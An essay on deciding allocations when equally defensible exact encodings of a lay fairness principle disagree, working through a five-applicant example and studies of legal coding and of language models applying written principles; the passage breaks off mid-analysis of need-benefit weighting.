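# Deciding an allocation when equally defensible encodings of a fairness principle disagree

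## From a stated principle to an exact rule: the problem and a worked example

Hospitals, charities and governments often have less to give out than people need, so somebody has to decide who goes without. Most people have views on how to decide, such as helping the sickest first, or giving nobody a second helping until everyone has had a first. A *lay principle* is a fairness principle stated in ordinary words like these, before anyone has made it exact. A computer cannot apply it until someone turns it into a rule that gives a definite answer for every applicant. The problem is how to allocate when several rules fit the principle equally well but pick different people.

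In health care, surveys consistently find that the public supports the principle of giving priority to severe conditions, even where other treatments would achieve more, according to *Reassessing onco-exceptionalism*. What people mean by severity is less clear. In the interview study *It’s hard to say anything definitive about what severity really is*, which held group discussions with 59 Norwegian adults, severity came up both as a personal experience that the patient knows best and as a fact to be settled by objective criteria. Official wording can be just as open to interpretation. Norway's priority-setting policy, as described in *Needs assessment in long-term care*, gives a measure more priority the more severe the person's condition and the greater the expected benefit, and less priority the more resources it requires. Officials then have to weigh these considerations against one another,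 which a care manager can do case by case but a program can do only if it is given the weights.

An *encoding* is an exact, executable rule offered as a rendering of a lay principle. The *specifier* is the person, team or model that writes it. "Executable" means that the rule yields an allocation from the applicants' data with no further judgement, so the specifier has to make choices that the original principle never raised. For the principle "help those in greatest need, but not where help does little good", the specifier has to decide how to measure need and good, how little good counts as little, whether applicants who fall short are excluded or only given lower priority, and how to handle ties. A committee can leave these questions open until a case depends on them, but they have to be settled before a program can run, and the programmer may settle them without noticing that there was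 a choice to make.

Even the word "fair" can be made exact in several ways. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives a case with two people and three goods. The first person values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. If fairness means equality, the first person should get the third good and the second person the first good. Each then has a good they value at 35, and nobody gets the second good. If fairness means making the worse-off person as well off as possible, the first person should get the first good and the second person the other two, for totals of 45 and 65.

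Asking people which outcomes look fair may not separate such definitions. In *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025) asked participants in an online experiment whether they found their share of a pirate treasure acceptable. When the share was worth at least an equal fraction of the whole by the participant's own valuation, 85% accepted it, compared with 78% when it could fall short of that by up to the value of one item. The difference was not statistically significant, though a larger sample might have shown a significant one.

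### Who writes the rule

Software that ranks people for aid already exists, and at least one current project aims to base the ranking on public moral judgement. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model designed to learn from volunteers' choices in dilemmas where the aid budget never covers everyone. The model estimates how much weight the volunteers give to each of seven ethical criteria. A separate component scores households on the same criteria from an intake questionnaire, and a planner then spends the budget and draws up a queue for human review. The system may not reject anyone on its own. So far Nowak has trained the model only on a synthetic population, using 5.6 million simulated sessions and moral weights fixed in advance. The model recovered the ranking of the criteria set by those weights exactly. This is good evidence that the estimation works for people who choose as the simulation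 assumes, but it doesn't yet show what real people think. Nowak has also used the trained model to score households from four real surveys, but those surveys contain no judgements about who should have received aid.

The public would supply the weights in this system, but a specifier still wrote much of the rule. Nowak set by hand the formulas that turn a questionnaire into scores, and could have chosen different numbers for them. One formula, an index of deprivation, gives 40% of its weight to how far a household's resources fall short of a minimum budget, 30% to poor food consumption, 20% to the household's strategies for coping with hunger and 10% to the state of its shelter.

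The last step, turning scores into a queue, matters even more. In a trial run on 400,000 simulated households, the planner ranked aid packages by how much need they would relieve per dollar. Only 384 of the 1,000 households with the highest moral scores received a package. The other 616 were, if anything, slightly needier, but they tended to be larger and so cost more to help. Their median monthly budget was about one and a half times that of the households served. Nowak attributes this to the planner's objective and warns that a programme might need an explicit equity constraint. The result also illustrates the general problem, since "rank by need" and "rank by need relieved per dollar" are both exact rules, and either could be what people mean by helping the neediest first on a fixed budget.

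If a language model is given only the stated principle and left to decide the allocation, the model chooses the encoding, and nobody can read it. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models treasure-sharing questions and examined the written reasoning of three of them. The standard of fairness depended heavily on how the question was framed. A model that could see everyone's bundles and had to say whether its own was acceptable usually reasoned about fair shares or envy, but when asked whether it would keep its bundle or swap, it reasoned about its own payoff. These were older open models judging their own share rather than dividing goods among other people, so the result applies only loosely to a current model in charge of an allocation. Another reason to use an explicit rule is that, once it is published, applicants who lose out can inspect and challenge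 it, and an auditor can run it again.

A language model can also write the rule down, which makes its choices visible. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models each turn ten provisions of European Union law into trees of yes-or-no conditions. They then used a logic solver to find the combinations of facts on which two trees gave different verdicts. Trees that had mostly the same structure still gave different verdicts in many cases. The models split into two groups of similar size on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits using biometric data to sort people by race for law enforcement, and legal commentators are divided on the same point.

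Human specifiers also diverge. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) cites a study by Witt and colleagues in which legally trained coders of the Australian Copyright Act produced different rules unless they had first agreed on the key terms. Professionals draft statutes and try to be precise, so principles stated by laypeople probably leave a specifier at least as much room for interpretation.

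### Five applicants and two places

Suppose a programme has two places and five applicants, A to E. Each applicant has a score out of ten for need (how badly off they are without a place) and another for benefit (how much a place would help them). Everyone involved accepts the principle "help those in greatest need, but not where help does little good".

In real programmes, the most deprived households may not be the ones that benefit most from aid. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) examined the trade-off between reaching the two groups, using data from a charity's cash transfers in Kenya. It concluded that targeting by deprivation alone was unattractive under standard welfare criteria unless the planner cared about redistribution to an extreme degree.

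Three specifiers each encode the principle as a scoring rule, and the two applicants with the highest scores get the places. The first specifier's rule, Low bar, sets an applicant's score equal to need if benefit is at least 3, and to 0 otherwise. The second specifier's rule, Average, uses the mean of need and benefit. The third specifier's rule, High bar, is the same as Low bar except that benefit must be at least 5.

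| Applicant | Need | Benefit | Low bar | Average | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 9 |
| B | 10 | 3 | 10 | 6.5 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7.5 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| E | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Selected | | | A and B | A and C | A and D |

A wins a place every time and E never does. The second place goes to a different person under each rule.

Low bar and High bar differ only in the minimum benefit they require, and this difference affects only B, who has the greatest need and the least to gain. B's benefit of 3 just clears the lower bar. Raising the bar to 5 drops B's score from 10 to 0, which lets D in. Average has no bar, so low benefit lowers an applicant's score but never excludes anyone, and each point of benefit makes up for a missing point of need. Under the two bars, C's benefit of 9 only qualifies C for the ranking, but under Average it puts C half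 a point ahead of D.

Someone might object that one of the three encodings misreads the principle, for example because Average has no real "but not" in it, or because a bar of 3 hardly excludes anybody. An encoding is *admissible* if it passes agreed tests of fidelity to the lay principle, and whether it does is a separate question. We assume here that all three are admissible and *equally defensible*, meaning that no available reason favours one over another.

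B, C and D are then *contested recipients*, claimants whom some admissible encodings select and others reject. *Sensitivity* is how much the allocation changes when one admissible encoding replaces another. If two encodings select the sets of people S₁ and S₂, one simple measure of sensitivity is the share of places that go to different people, which is the number of people in S₁ but not in S₂ divided by the number of places. For any two of the three encodings, that share is one in two. Another simple measure is the share of all applicants who are contested recipients, which is three in five.

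Both figures are high because the example is small and its applicants were chosen to bring the differences out.

Real cases can show far less disagreement between encodings. Bae compares two readings of a Korean provision on whether growing firms still count as small or medium enterprises, and they diverge on 189 of 10,901 yearly records, under 2%. Disagreement also depends on who applies. Without B in the pool, Low bar and High bar would both select A and D, so the choice between them would not affect the outcome.

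### Uncertain facts and rival principles

Two other difficulties look much like this one and call for different remedies.

The first is uncertainty about the facts, such as how ill B is and whether a place would really help B so little. If a second assessment raised B's benefit from 3 to 6, B would score 10 under Low bar, 8 under Average and 10 under High bar, and all three rules would select A and B. But if the second assessment confirmed the 3, and everyone knew all there is to know about the five applicants, the encodings would disagree exactly as before.

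An election supplies a real case of disagreement that better data would not remove. Coppola (2026), in *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, ran three readings of the Italian electoral law on the votes of the 2022 general election. The readings carry out the same elementary steps on a different schedule. The one that officials use and the most literal sequential one, run in the order of the official worksheets, differ by eight deputies: four lose their seats and four others gain them. Coppola then perturbed the vote tallies at random, by more than the likely error in the data, and the differences between the readings persisted in every draw. A perfect count would not tell an official which reading to run. (Coppola counts a reading as admissible if it performs the operations in the text in an order the text allows, and grants that a court might accept only the official one.)

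The other difficulty is conflict between people who hold different principles. Suppose one citizen thinks only need should count and another thinks only benefit should. The first would choose A and B, the second A and C. Both rules are exact, but the citizens disagree morally, and they might settle that disagreement by a vote or a compromise. Blending their views is also risky. Nowak warns that a single score fitted to the judgements of many cultures could yield a rule that none of them holds. In the example, by contrast, everyone accepts the same sentence, and they disagree only when specifiers turn that sentence into an exact rule.

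In practice the line is harder to draw. People who agree on a sentence may have understood it differently, and a concrete case can reveal that. Hosseini and colleagues cite work by Uhde and colleagues (2020) in which respondents preferred different distributive principles when they considered a situation in the abstract than when they had concrete examples. Someone who endorses the principle about need and benefit may never have thought about an applicant like B.

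### Four responses

An allocator who has three admissible encodings and two places to fill can respond in at least four ways. Under an *agreement rule*, the allocator acts only on what every admissible encoding supports. A *robust allocation* is the one whose worst result across the admissible encodings is best. In a *lottery across encodings*, the allocator draws one encoding at random, with stated weights, and follows it. In a *referral*, the allocator sends the open question back to the people whose principle it is, or to their representatives.

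## Which encodings count as equally defensible, and how far they diverge

The three encodings in the example give the second place to three different people, and so far we have assumed that each is faithful to the principle. An allocator has to check this, because almost any rule has some connection to need or benefit, and if every such rule counted, nearly every applicant would be a contested recipient. The encodings that pass the agreed tests of fidelity form the *admissible set*. The people running the programme should agree on the tests before they see whom each encoding selects. Otherwise they could choose tests that admit the encoding that selects the applicant they prefer.

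Four tests seem reasonable. The first is that an encoding should fit the words, which means at least that every part of the principle's wording can affect some decision. "Rank by need" fails this test as an encoding of "help those in greatest need, but not where help does little good", because the second half of the sentence never affects a decision. "Rank by benefit" fails because the first half never does. Low bar passes, since it would turn away an applicant with a benefit of 2.

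An encoding should also match people's verdicts on clear cases, meaning cases where everyone who accepts the principle agrees on the answer before seeing any rule. A has both more need and more benefit than D, so an encoding that put D ahead of A would fail this test. Average can fail it too. It gives an applicant with a need of 10 and a benefit of 0 a score of 5, ahead of E's 4, so a place could go to someone who would gain nothing from it while E went without. The "but not" in the principle seems to be there to prevent that. We can repair Average by giving a score of 0 to anyone whose benefit is 0, and also to anyone whose benefit is 1 if people's verdicts are just as firm there. None of the five applicants has a benefit below 3, so the repair changes nothing in the table, and we treat it as part of Average from now on.

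The third test requires a reason for each parameter, such as the 3 in Low bar, the 5 in High bar and the equal weights in Average. The specifier of Low bar might explain that assessors use 3 for the smallest improvement a recipient would notice. The specifier of High bar might point out that 5 is the middle of the scale, and the specifier of Average might say that the principle includes need and benefit without ranking them. These reasons are weak, and none is clearly stronger than the others, but the test still excludes parameters for which a specifier can give no reason.

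Finally, an encoding should be consistent, and some natural-sounding rules aren't. One example is "if two people's needs are within one point, prefer the one who benefits more; otherwise prefer the needier". Suppose three people have needs of 9, 8 and 7 and benefits of 3, 4 and 5. The second beats the first on benefit, the third beats the second on benefit, and the first beats the third on need. With one place to fill, the rule can't select anyone, because each person loses to one of the others.

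*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) counts a way of interpreting a rule as reasonable if it meets three criteria, which correspond roughly to the tests of words, reasons and consistency above. The interpretation must rely on the rule's text (relevance), there must be logical support, legal or practical, for how the interpreter applies the rule (groundedness), and the reasoning must be coherent and free of contradictions (consistency).

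The list lacks a check against verdicts on particular cases. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) includes one in its method for turning law into code. The coder compares the decision she would make in a scenario with the one a reasoning program derives from her code, and any mismatch sends the case back for review. A lay principle probably needs this check even more than a statute does, because the people who wrote it chose their words less carefully, and their verdicts may be better evidence of what they meant than the wording is.

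### Rival encodings and mistaken ones

An encoding that fails the tests is mistaken, while two that both pass but select different people are rivals. A mistaken encoding should be fixed, and nobody should balance it against a correct one or draw lots between them. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) cites the example of "robodebt", an Australian government system that matched data automatically to find people whom the welfare agency had supposedly overpaid. Its rules were exact and executable but wrong in law. The government raised hundreds of thousands of false debts and later reached a class action settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

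Calling two encodings equally defensible means only that people have found no reason to favour one of them. It doesn't mean that no such reason exists, which would be a claim about the principle itself. If people stop looking too early, they may count a mistaken encoding as a defensible rival. Suppose the programme's founders once discussed an applicant like B and decided to turn her away, but nobody has since read the minutes. Low bar and High bar will look equally defensible until someone reads them and learns that Low bar is mistaken.

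The coders in Witt and colleagues' experiment, described below, were in a similar position. They worked only from the provisions of a statute, and the research team used the case law only afterwards, to bring the code closer to what courts had decided. A few hours of reading case law would rule out some readings that look equally good from the statute alone. Courts usually have not ruled on what a lay principle means, so the search for reasons to prefer one encoding is harder to finish. An allocator who calls two encodings equally defensible should therefore be ready to list which documents were read, who was asked and which clear cases were tried.

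### Is a bar at 2 a different encoding from a bar at 3?

Someone could propose Low bar with the bar at 2 instead of 3, and someone else could propose 2.5. Whether these proposals add two members to the admissible set depends on what makes two encodings the same.

Counting encodings by their text gives the largest number, since every change to the code makes a new one. That number is clearly too high, because a rule that adds need and benefit (Sum) ranks people exactly as one that averages them (Average). One could instead count two encodings as one if they give the same verdicts on every possible applicant. Sum and Average are then the same, and so are bars at 2.5 and 3 if benefit scores are whole numbers. Bars at 2 and 3 still count as two encodings, because they give different verdicts on an applicant with a benefit of 2.

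A narrower count treats bars as the same encoding if they select the same people from those who actually applied. In the example, the nine whole-number bars yield only three allocations, since bars from 0 to 3 select A and B, bars from 4 to 6 select A and D, and bars at 7 and 8 select A and C. The highest bars probably fail the test of clear cases anyway, because they exclude D, whose benefit of 6 out of 10 is hard to describe as "little good". Under this count, the number of encodings can change when someone joins or leaves the queue. A coarser count groups encodings by the idea behind the rule, which gives two in the example, one that uses benefit as a condition of entry and one that trades it off against need.

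The choice matters when the number of encodings serves as a weight, as in a lottery that gives each encoding an equal chance and in some measures of disagreement. It doesn't matter for some other purposes, such as identifying contested recipients, because B is contested whether one admissible bar excludes her or ten do.

One such measure is the Shannon entropy that He and colleagues use. If a share *p* of the interpreters answer yes and the rest answer no, the entropy is

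H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy is 0 when all interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five interpreters, a split of four to one gives 0.72 and a split of three to two gives 0.97. In the example, one encoding out of three selects B, so the entropy for B is 0.92. If we add the rule with a bar at 2, two encodings out of four select B and the entropy rises to 1, even though we have learned nothing new about B or the principle.

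He and colleagues found a form of this problem in their own data. They had one model apply 12 interpretive strategies to each rule, then looked for a smaller set that would produce most of the disagreement. They started with the two strategies that disagreed most and kept adding whichever one raised the entropy most. After three or four strategies the gains were negligible, and further additions often lowered the entropy. For most purposes, then, the 12 strategies gave about four different readings. The researchers suggest that the range of reasonable readings may be narrower than they had assumed, or that their list, which they admit was ad hoc, has gaps.

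### People encoding the same text

Programmers can get very different results when they encode even a seemingly simple rule, such as a speed limit. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of one. Working alone, each wrote a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets, using speeds recorded by a sensor in a car over an hour-long commute. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* recounts that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

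The programmers all had the same exact figures for the car's speed and the limit, so uncertainty about the facts can't explain the spread. They had to decide things that a police officer with a speed gun never faces. A sensor that takes readings continuously may record hundreds in a row above the limit, and the law doesn't settle whether those count as one offence or hundreds. On hilly ground, the car also went over the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to it, which is a reason to allow drivers a small margin. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), the researchers attributed the variation to such assumptions, including whether a program should enforce the letter of the law or its intent.

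Not all of these programs would belong in an admissible set. Robohub also reports that the programmers told the researchers they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. If a programmer thinks her own program gives the wrong answer for an ordinary driver, that program fails the test of clear cases, though the programmers may have been objecting to automated enforcement in general. They also had no legal training. The range from no tickets to one per reading is therefore better evidence of how far untested encodings can diverge than of how far equally defensible ones do.

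In late 2020, Witt and colleagues had three legally trained research assistants convert parts of the Australian Copyright Act into code. The assistants had up to seven and a half hours a week for two weeks. In the first week, they worked separately on the exceptions for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. In the second week, they met for two hours to draft a shared list of key terms, then separately encoded the provisions on what copyright is, which works have it and what infringes it. Witt and colleagues measured the similarity between two coders' work as the number of items they had in common divided by the average number of items each had written.

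| Average similarity between coders | Week 1 | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Whole rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Terms, after manual cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Whole rules, after manual cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The meeting seems to have helped a good deal with terms, probably because the coders left it with a common list to work from. It helped much less with whole rules, which hardly ever matched until the researchers standardised names, put verbs in the present tense and removed words like "the". The researchers acknowledge that the comparison between weeks is also rough, because there were only three coders and the provisions were different.

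The bigger problem is that these figures compare the text of the encodings rather than the results they produce. For the purpose of research or study, one coder wrote a single term and another wrote eight, separating research from study and lecturing from teaching. For a provision on commercial rental that doesn't apply to computer programs, one coder wrote a single rule containing "not a computer program", while another wrote a general rule, an exception and a statement that the exception wins. Both versions are valid and aim at the same result. *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2021), an earlier report on the experiment, named three likely causes of the divergence that remained: the complexity of statutory interpretation, differences in how finely coders divided the text, and the workings of the coding language. The workings of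 the coding language have nothing to do with what the law means, and differences in how finely coders divide the text often don't either. Coders whose files share almost no text might therefore still decide nearly every case the same way.

Cristani and colleagues, whose team shares a member with Witt's, tested whether encoded laws produce the correct verdicts. They trained 30 people, jurists and non-jurists, in a logic for writing legal rules and kept the 14 who passed a test. These 14 encoded seven texts from Italian criminal and private law, and then scenarios to which the texts applied. Legal experts had already worked out what the law required in each scenario, and the researchers used a reasoning program to check whether the code led to the same result. On average, 6% of the results were wrong. The researchers conclude that legal coding is reliable.

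This is much more encouraging than the copyright figures, but the conditions were favourable. The coders had passed a selection test, followed common guidelines and could correct their work after discussing it with others. The researchers expect more errors when one person encodes the law and another encodes the scenarios. Measuring an error rate also requires a right answer, and rival encodings of a lay principle don't have one.

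Two of the scenarios show that whether coders agree can depend on the case. In one, a woman agreed by telephone to buy a set of knives after testing them, and every coder classified this as a sale. In the other, a man poisoned his brother with arsenic after years of abuse, and the coders reached contradictory conclusions. The code for the homicide article led to life imprisonment because of the poison and the premeditation. One coder thought the abuse amounted to provocation, a mitigating circumstance that would probably offset the poisoning but not the premeditation. Agreeing about the homicide article would not have been enough to settle the case, because the coders differed over which other facts and rules belonged in it.

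### AI models judging by the same rule

AI developers also write rules in ordinary language for models to apply, so researchers can have several models apply the same rule thousands of times and compare the results. In a study by He and colleagues, five models checked whether replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic published in 2023 to guide its model Claude. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

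The models disagreed most often about a fairness rule, which requires a reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. They failed to reach a unanimous verdict on it in 94% of conversations, compared with 21% for a rule on freedom of thought, expression and religion.

The models may have disagreed because of the wording rather than because equality is an especially vague idea. Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with equality. A soup recipe, for example, doesn't clearly recognise anyone's right to fair treatment, but it doesn't deny it either, so a judge has to decide whether silence counts as a breach. The models may have split over that while agreeing well enough about what discrimination is.

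In the same study, a single model judged replies under the 12 interpretive strategies. The equality rule, which had divided the five models most, was the most stable of all 56 rules in this test, with a maximum entropy of only 0.029. Presumably the model treated silence the same way under every strategy. A single figure for a principle's ambiguity therefore means little unless we know who the interpreters were and how they differed.

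These were open models from 2024 and 2025, much weaker than current ones. Stronger models probably make fewer careless errors. It is harder to predict whether they agree more about vague wording, and the nine models that Vernie and Grabmair tested in 2026 still disagreed about the EU's ban on sorting people by race. If newer models do agree more, that may be partly because they were trained on similar data, and such agreement would be weak evidence that the rule is clear.

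In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) worked on a larger scale with stronger models, though these too are now old. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing the task as asked and serving the interests of a business, and collected replies from 12 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The newest were Claude 4 Opus, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. They scored how strongly each reply favoured each value from 0 to 6. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

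Those totals are weak evidence about encodings of a single principle, because the companies have different rules for their models and the researchers designed the requests to cause trouble. The relevant part of the study covers five OpenAI models that share one published specification of how they should behave. Three models, one of them among the five, received the whole document and judged whether each reply complied.

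By majority vote, the judges found that all five models broke the specification on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and 5.1% of requests where the models disagreed strongly with each other. The rate was 0.7% for the requests with the least disagreement and 9.7% for those with the most. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of faults in the specification, because if five quite different replies all break the rules, perhaps no reply could have kept them. That seems right in some cases, such as when one principle requires a model to assume the user's best intentions and another requires it to withhold risky information. But hard requests could also cause both the disagreement and the failures, so the correlation doesn't establish that the specification is at fault in any given case.

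The judges are the closest parallel to several specifiers reading one text, and they often disagreed. Each pair of judges gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of replies. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, one judge accepted the reply because nothing in it was false. Another rejected it because leaving out well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. Both readings of "factual" are easy to defend. The researchers checked such disagreements and attribute most to different interpretations of the principles and few to oversights.

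How the judges' verdicts are combined also makes a large difference. The 9.7% of high-disagreement requests above are those where a majority of judges objected to each reply. If an objection from any one judge is enough, the figure is 49.4%.

When readers disagree about a case, it helps to know whether the rules conflict or simply don't cover it. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) define three ways a set of principles can compare two replies: *consensus* if at least one principle favours one reply and none favours the other, *conflict* if two principles favour different replies, and *indifference* if no principle favours either. Using 21 principles and two collections of paired chatbot replies, they found conflict in 15% to 20% of pairs. Human annotators had already marked which reply they preferred in each pair. Their choices went against a consensus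 of the principles in 28.9% of cases in one collection and 14.4% in the other.

Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which may be too harsh. The language model GPT-4o decided which reply each principle favoured, so an annotator who read a principle differently would also have counted as arbitrary. GPT-4o's own preferences went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, as one would expect when they are compared with its own readings of the principles. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

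The same three labels apply to encodings as well as principles. Of the ten pairs of applicants, five are cases of consensus, because all three encodings rank A above C, D and E, and rank both C and D above E. The other five pairs are conflicts, and four of them involve B. Two applicants with the same need and the same benefit would be a case of indifference, an ordinary tie that no encoding in the set would break. A conflict needn't affect the allocation. Low bar ranks B above A and the other two encodings rank A above B, but A gets a place under all three.

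### Bringing interpreters closer together

Witt's coders produced more similar encodings when they agreed on terms first. Witt and his colleagues also tried two other ways to reduce disagreement, and both have counterparts in allocation.

One way to reduce disagreement is to give every interpreter the same reading strategy. He and colleagues took 12 strategies from a manual of statutory interpretation by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. A "narrow" reading, for example, keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words, while a "broad" one follows the purpose behind them. They gave all five models the same strategy and had them apply the five most contested rules to 5,000 conversations. For the equality rule, average entropy fell from 0.81 with no strategy to 0.55 with the best one, which treats any list in a rule as complete. A narrow reading lowered it only to 0.79. For a rule about preferring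 human control, the best strategy reduced entropy from 0.64 to 0.43, but a broad reading raised it slightly to 0.66.

No strategy worked best for every rule, and some created disagreement in conversations where there had been none. Without a strategy, all five models tended to read the rules broadly. A specifier who has never thought about interpretation probably also favours one kind of reading by default.

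The other way is to rewrite the rule. Here He and colleagues had a single model judge replies under all 12 strategies, and a second, smaller model proposed new wordings that would reduce the entropy. In one version the second model simply received examples of difficult conversations and offered ten revisions per round, and the researchers kept the best one each time. In the other they trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for agreement and a smaller reward for staying close to the original text. They tested the results on 5,000 fresh conversations. These are the entropies for the revisions they selected:

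| Subject of the rule | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and association | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement almost disappeared, and most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings saw no substantial change of meaning in these revisions. But the original rule on torture required a reply to "discourage and oppose" it, while the revised rule only requires a reply not to promote or condone it. The rules on privacy and freedom of thought changed similarly, from a duty to respect them to a duty not to violate them. The soup recipe now passes all three rules without argument. The revised rules may match the original intent, but they demand something different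 and weaker.

Most revisions from the version without training failed the human check. One turned the rule about minimising long-term risks for humanity into a requirement to include an original song or rhyme that teaches positive behaviour. Interpreters can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, but the revision would immediately fail the test of fitting the words, so agreement among interpreters can't serve as a test of fidelity by itself. He and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee that a revised rule matches what the rulemaker intended, and they see a need for a final human review.

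The programme with two places could take the same shortcut by rewriting "where help does little good" as "where the benefit score is below 3". If it then ranked everyone else by need, every reader would select A and B. The entropy would be zero, and C and D would lose the second place because of a number that the people who accepted the original sentence never discussed.

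## Whether disagreement shows that the principle is underdetermined

A principle is *underdetermined* for a case when its content, fully understood, does not settle that case. Since the three encodings in the example each give the second place to someone different, it is natural to conclude that the principle is underdetermined here. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. If the principle settled who gets the second place, all correct encodings would agree about it.
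2. Low bar, Average and High bar are all correct encodings.
3. They disagree about who gets the second place.
4. So the principle does not settle who gets the second place.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If the principle settled the matter, all correct encodings would agree, so these three would agree, and they don't. The first premise is hard to dispute, because a correct encoding is one that gives the principle's answer wherever the principle has one. Anyone can check the disagreement by running the rules.

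The remaining premise is that all three encodings are correct, but so far we know only that they are equally defensible. As the example of the unread minutes showed, an encoding can be as defensible as the others and still be mistaken.

Replacing "correct" with "equally defensible" throughout doesn't make the argument sound. The second premise becomes true, but the first becomes false, since a principle can settle a case even when people's evidence about the principle leaves several encodings equally defensible. The disagreement by itself shows only that either the principle doesn't settle the second place or at least two of the three encodings are wrong about it.

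Both can be true to some extent. The principle might rule out B but leave the choice between C and D open. Low bar would then be mistaken, and the principle would still be underdetermined.

### Possible causes of the disagreement over B

Encodings can disagree about an applicant for at least six reasons, and only some of them make the principle underdetermined. Applicant B, with a need of 10 and a benefit of 3, is a good test case.

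One possible cause is ambiguity. Perhaps some of the programme's founders used "little good" for help that a recipient would hardly notice, while others used it for anything less than half of what a place can do. B gets a place only on the first meaning. Each founder then holds a principle that settles the case, but the same sentence expresses two principles. The remedy is to ask the founders what they meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* notes that a speaker can resolve an ambiguity without departing from ordinary usage, for example by explaining that "child" meant somebody's offspring rather than a young person.

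Vagueness is different, because a speaker can't remove it by reporting what she meant. Someone who declares that "child" means anyone under eighteen has given the word a new, sharper use. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, illustrates the contrast with an invented word, "nice". If we are told only that a number is nice if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13, nothing settles whether 13, 14 and 15 are nice, so the word's meaning is incomplete. If we are instead given two complete definitions that conflict, the word has too much meaning and is ambiguous. "Little good" may be like the incomplete word. Usage may settle that a benefit of 1 is little good and a benefit of 6 isn't, but leave B's benefit of 3 unsettled.

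In such a case, people can know all the facts and still lack an answer. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, describes someone who remembers exactly what he told a friend at a party about voting for her. His words were ambiguous, and he was drunk enough that it is borderline whether he could make a promise at all, so he could not learn whether he had promised even by watching a recording of the evening.

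Some cases only look borderline because the method of checking is crude. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a boy who can't be classed as obese or not by looking at him. His mother can calculate his body mass index, and if that is inconclusive she can try other measures. He is what philosophers call an absolute borderline case only if no possible method would settle the question. A programme that scores benefit on a ten-point scale has probably not exhausted the possible methods, and a fuller description of what a place would do for B might make it obvious whether it does her "little good".

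Even an absolute borderline case doesn't have to leave the allocation undecided. Williams notes that a moral code could include a rule about its own borderline cases. If the people who accept the principle also accept that doubtful cases should count as doing enough good, B gets a place because her need is the greatest.

Another possible cause is that the founders never considered anyone like B, and pictured only applicants whose need and benefit were both high or both low. That by itself doesn't show that the principle is underdetermined, since people often have a firm view about a case as soon as they hear of it. In a 1902 dictionary entry quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called a statement vague if it is uncertain whether the speaker would have counted some possible situation as allowed or excluded, had he thought of it.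 The uncertainty must also come from the speaker's own habits of language rather than the interpreter's ignorance. The principle is therefore underdetermined for B if the founders would have had no settled response to her, but not if they would all have turned her away.

The encodings can therefore also disagree because people haven't yet given an answer that they would give if asked. All three could pass every test only because nobody had asked the right people the right question. Questions that sound unanswerable sometimes have answers. For example, the encyclopedia points out that one can find where a snake's tail begins by following the rib cage down to its end.

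Finally, one of the admitted encodings may be a poor one. Average ranks an applicant with a need of 1 and a benefit of 10 ahead of one who scores 5 on both. If everyone who holds the principle rejected that ranking, Average, the only rule that selects C, would fail the test of clear cases. That would rule out C, but Low bar and High bar would still disagree about B and D.

### Weighing need against benefit

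The remaining cause is a conflict inside the principle, which tells people to care about both need and benefit but not how much of one is worth how much of the other. B has the most need and the least benefit, so her case depends heavily on the exchange rate. Suppose a fully exact version of the principle would give each applicant a score of *w* × need + (1 − *w*) × benefit, where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. The contested recipients then score:

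- B: 3 + 7*w*
- C: 9 − 3*w*
- D: 6 + 2*w*

All three score 7.2 when *w* is 0.6. If *w* is lower, C comes out ahead of the other two, and if it is higher, B does. D never leads on any weighting, and gets a place only under rules that use a bar. (A gets the other place whatever the weight.)

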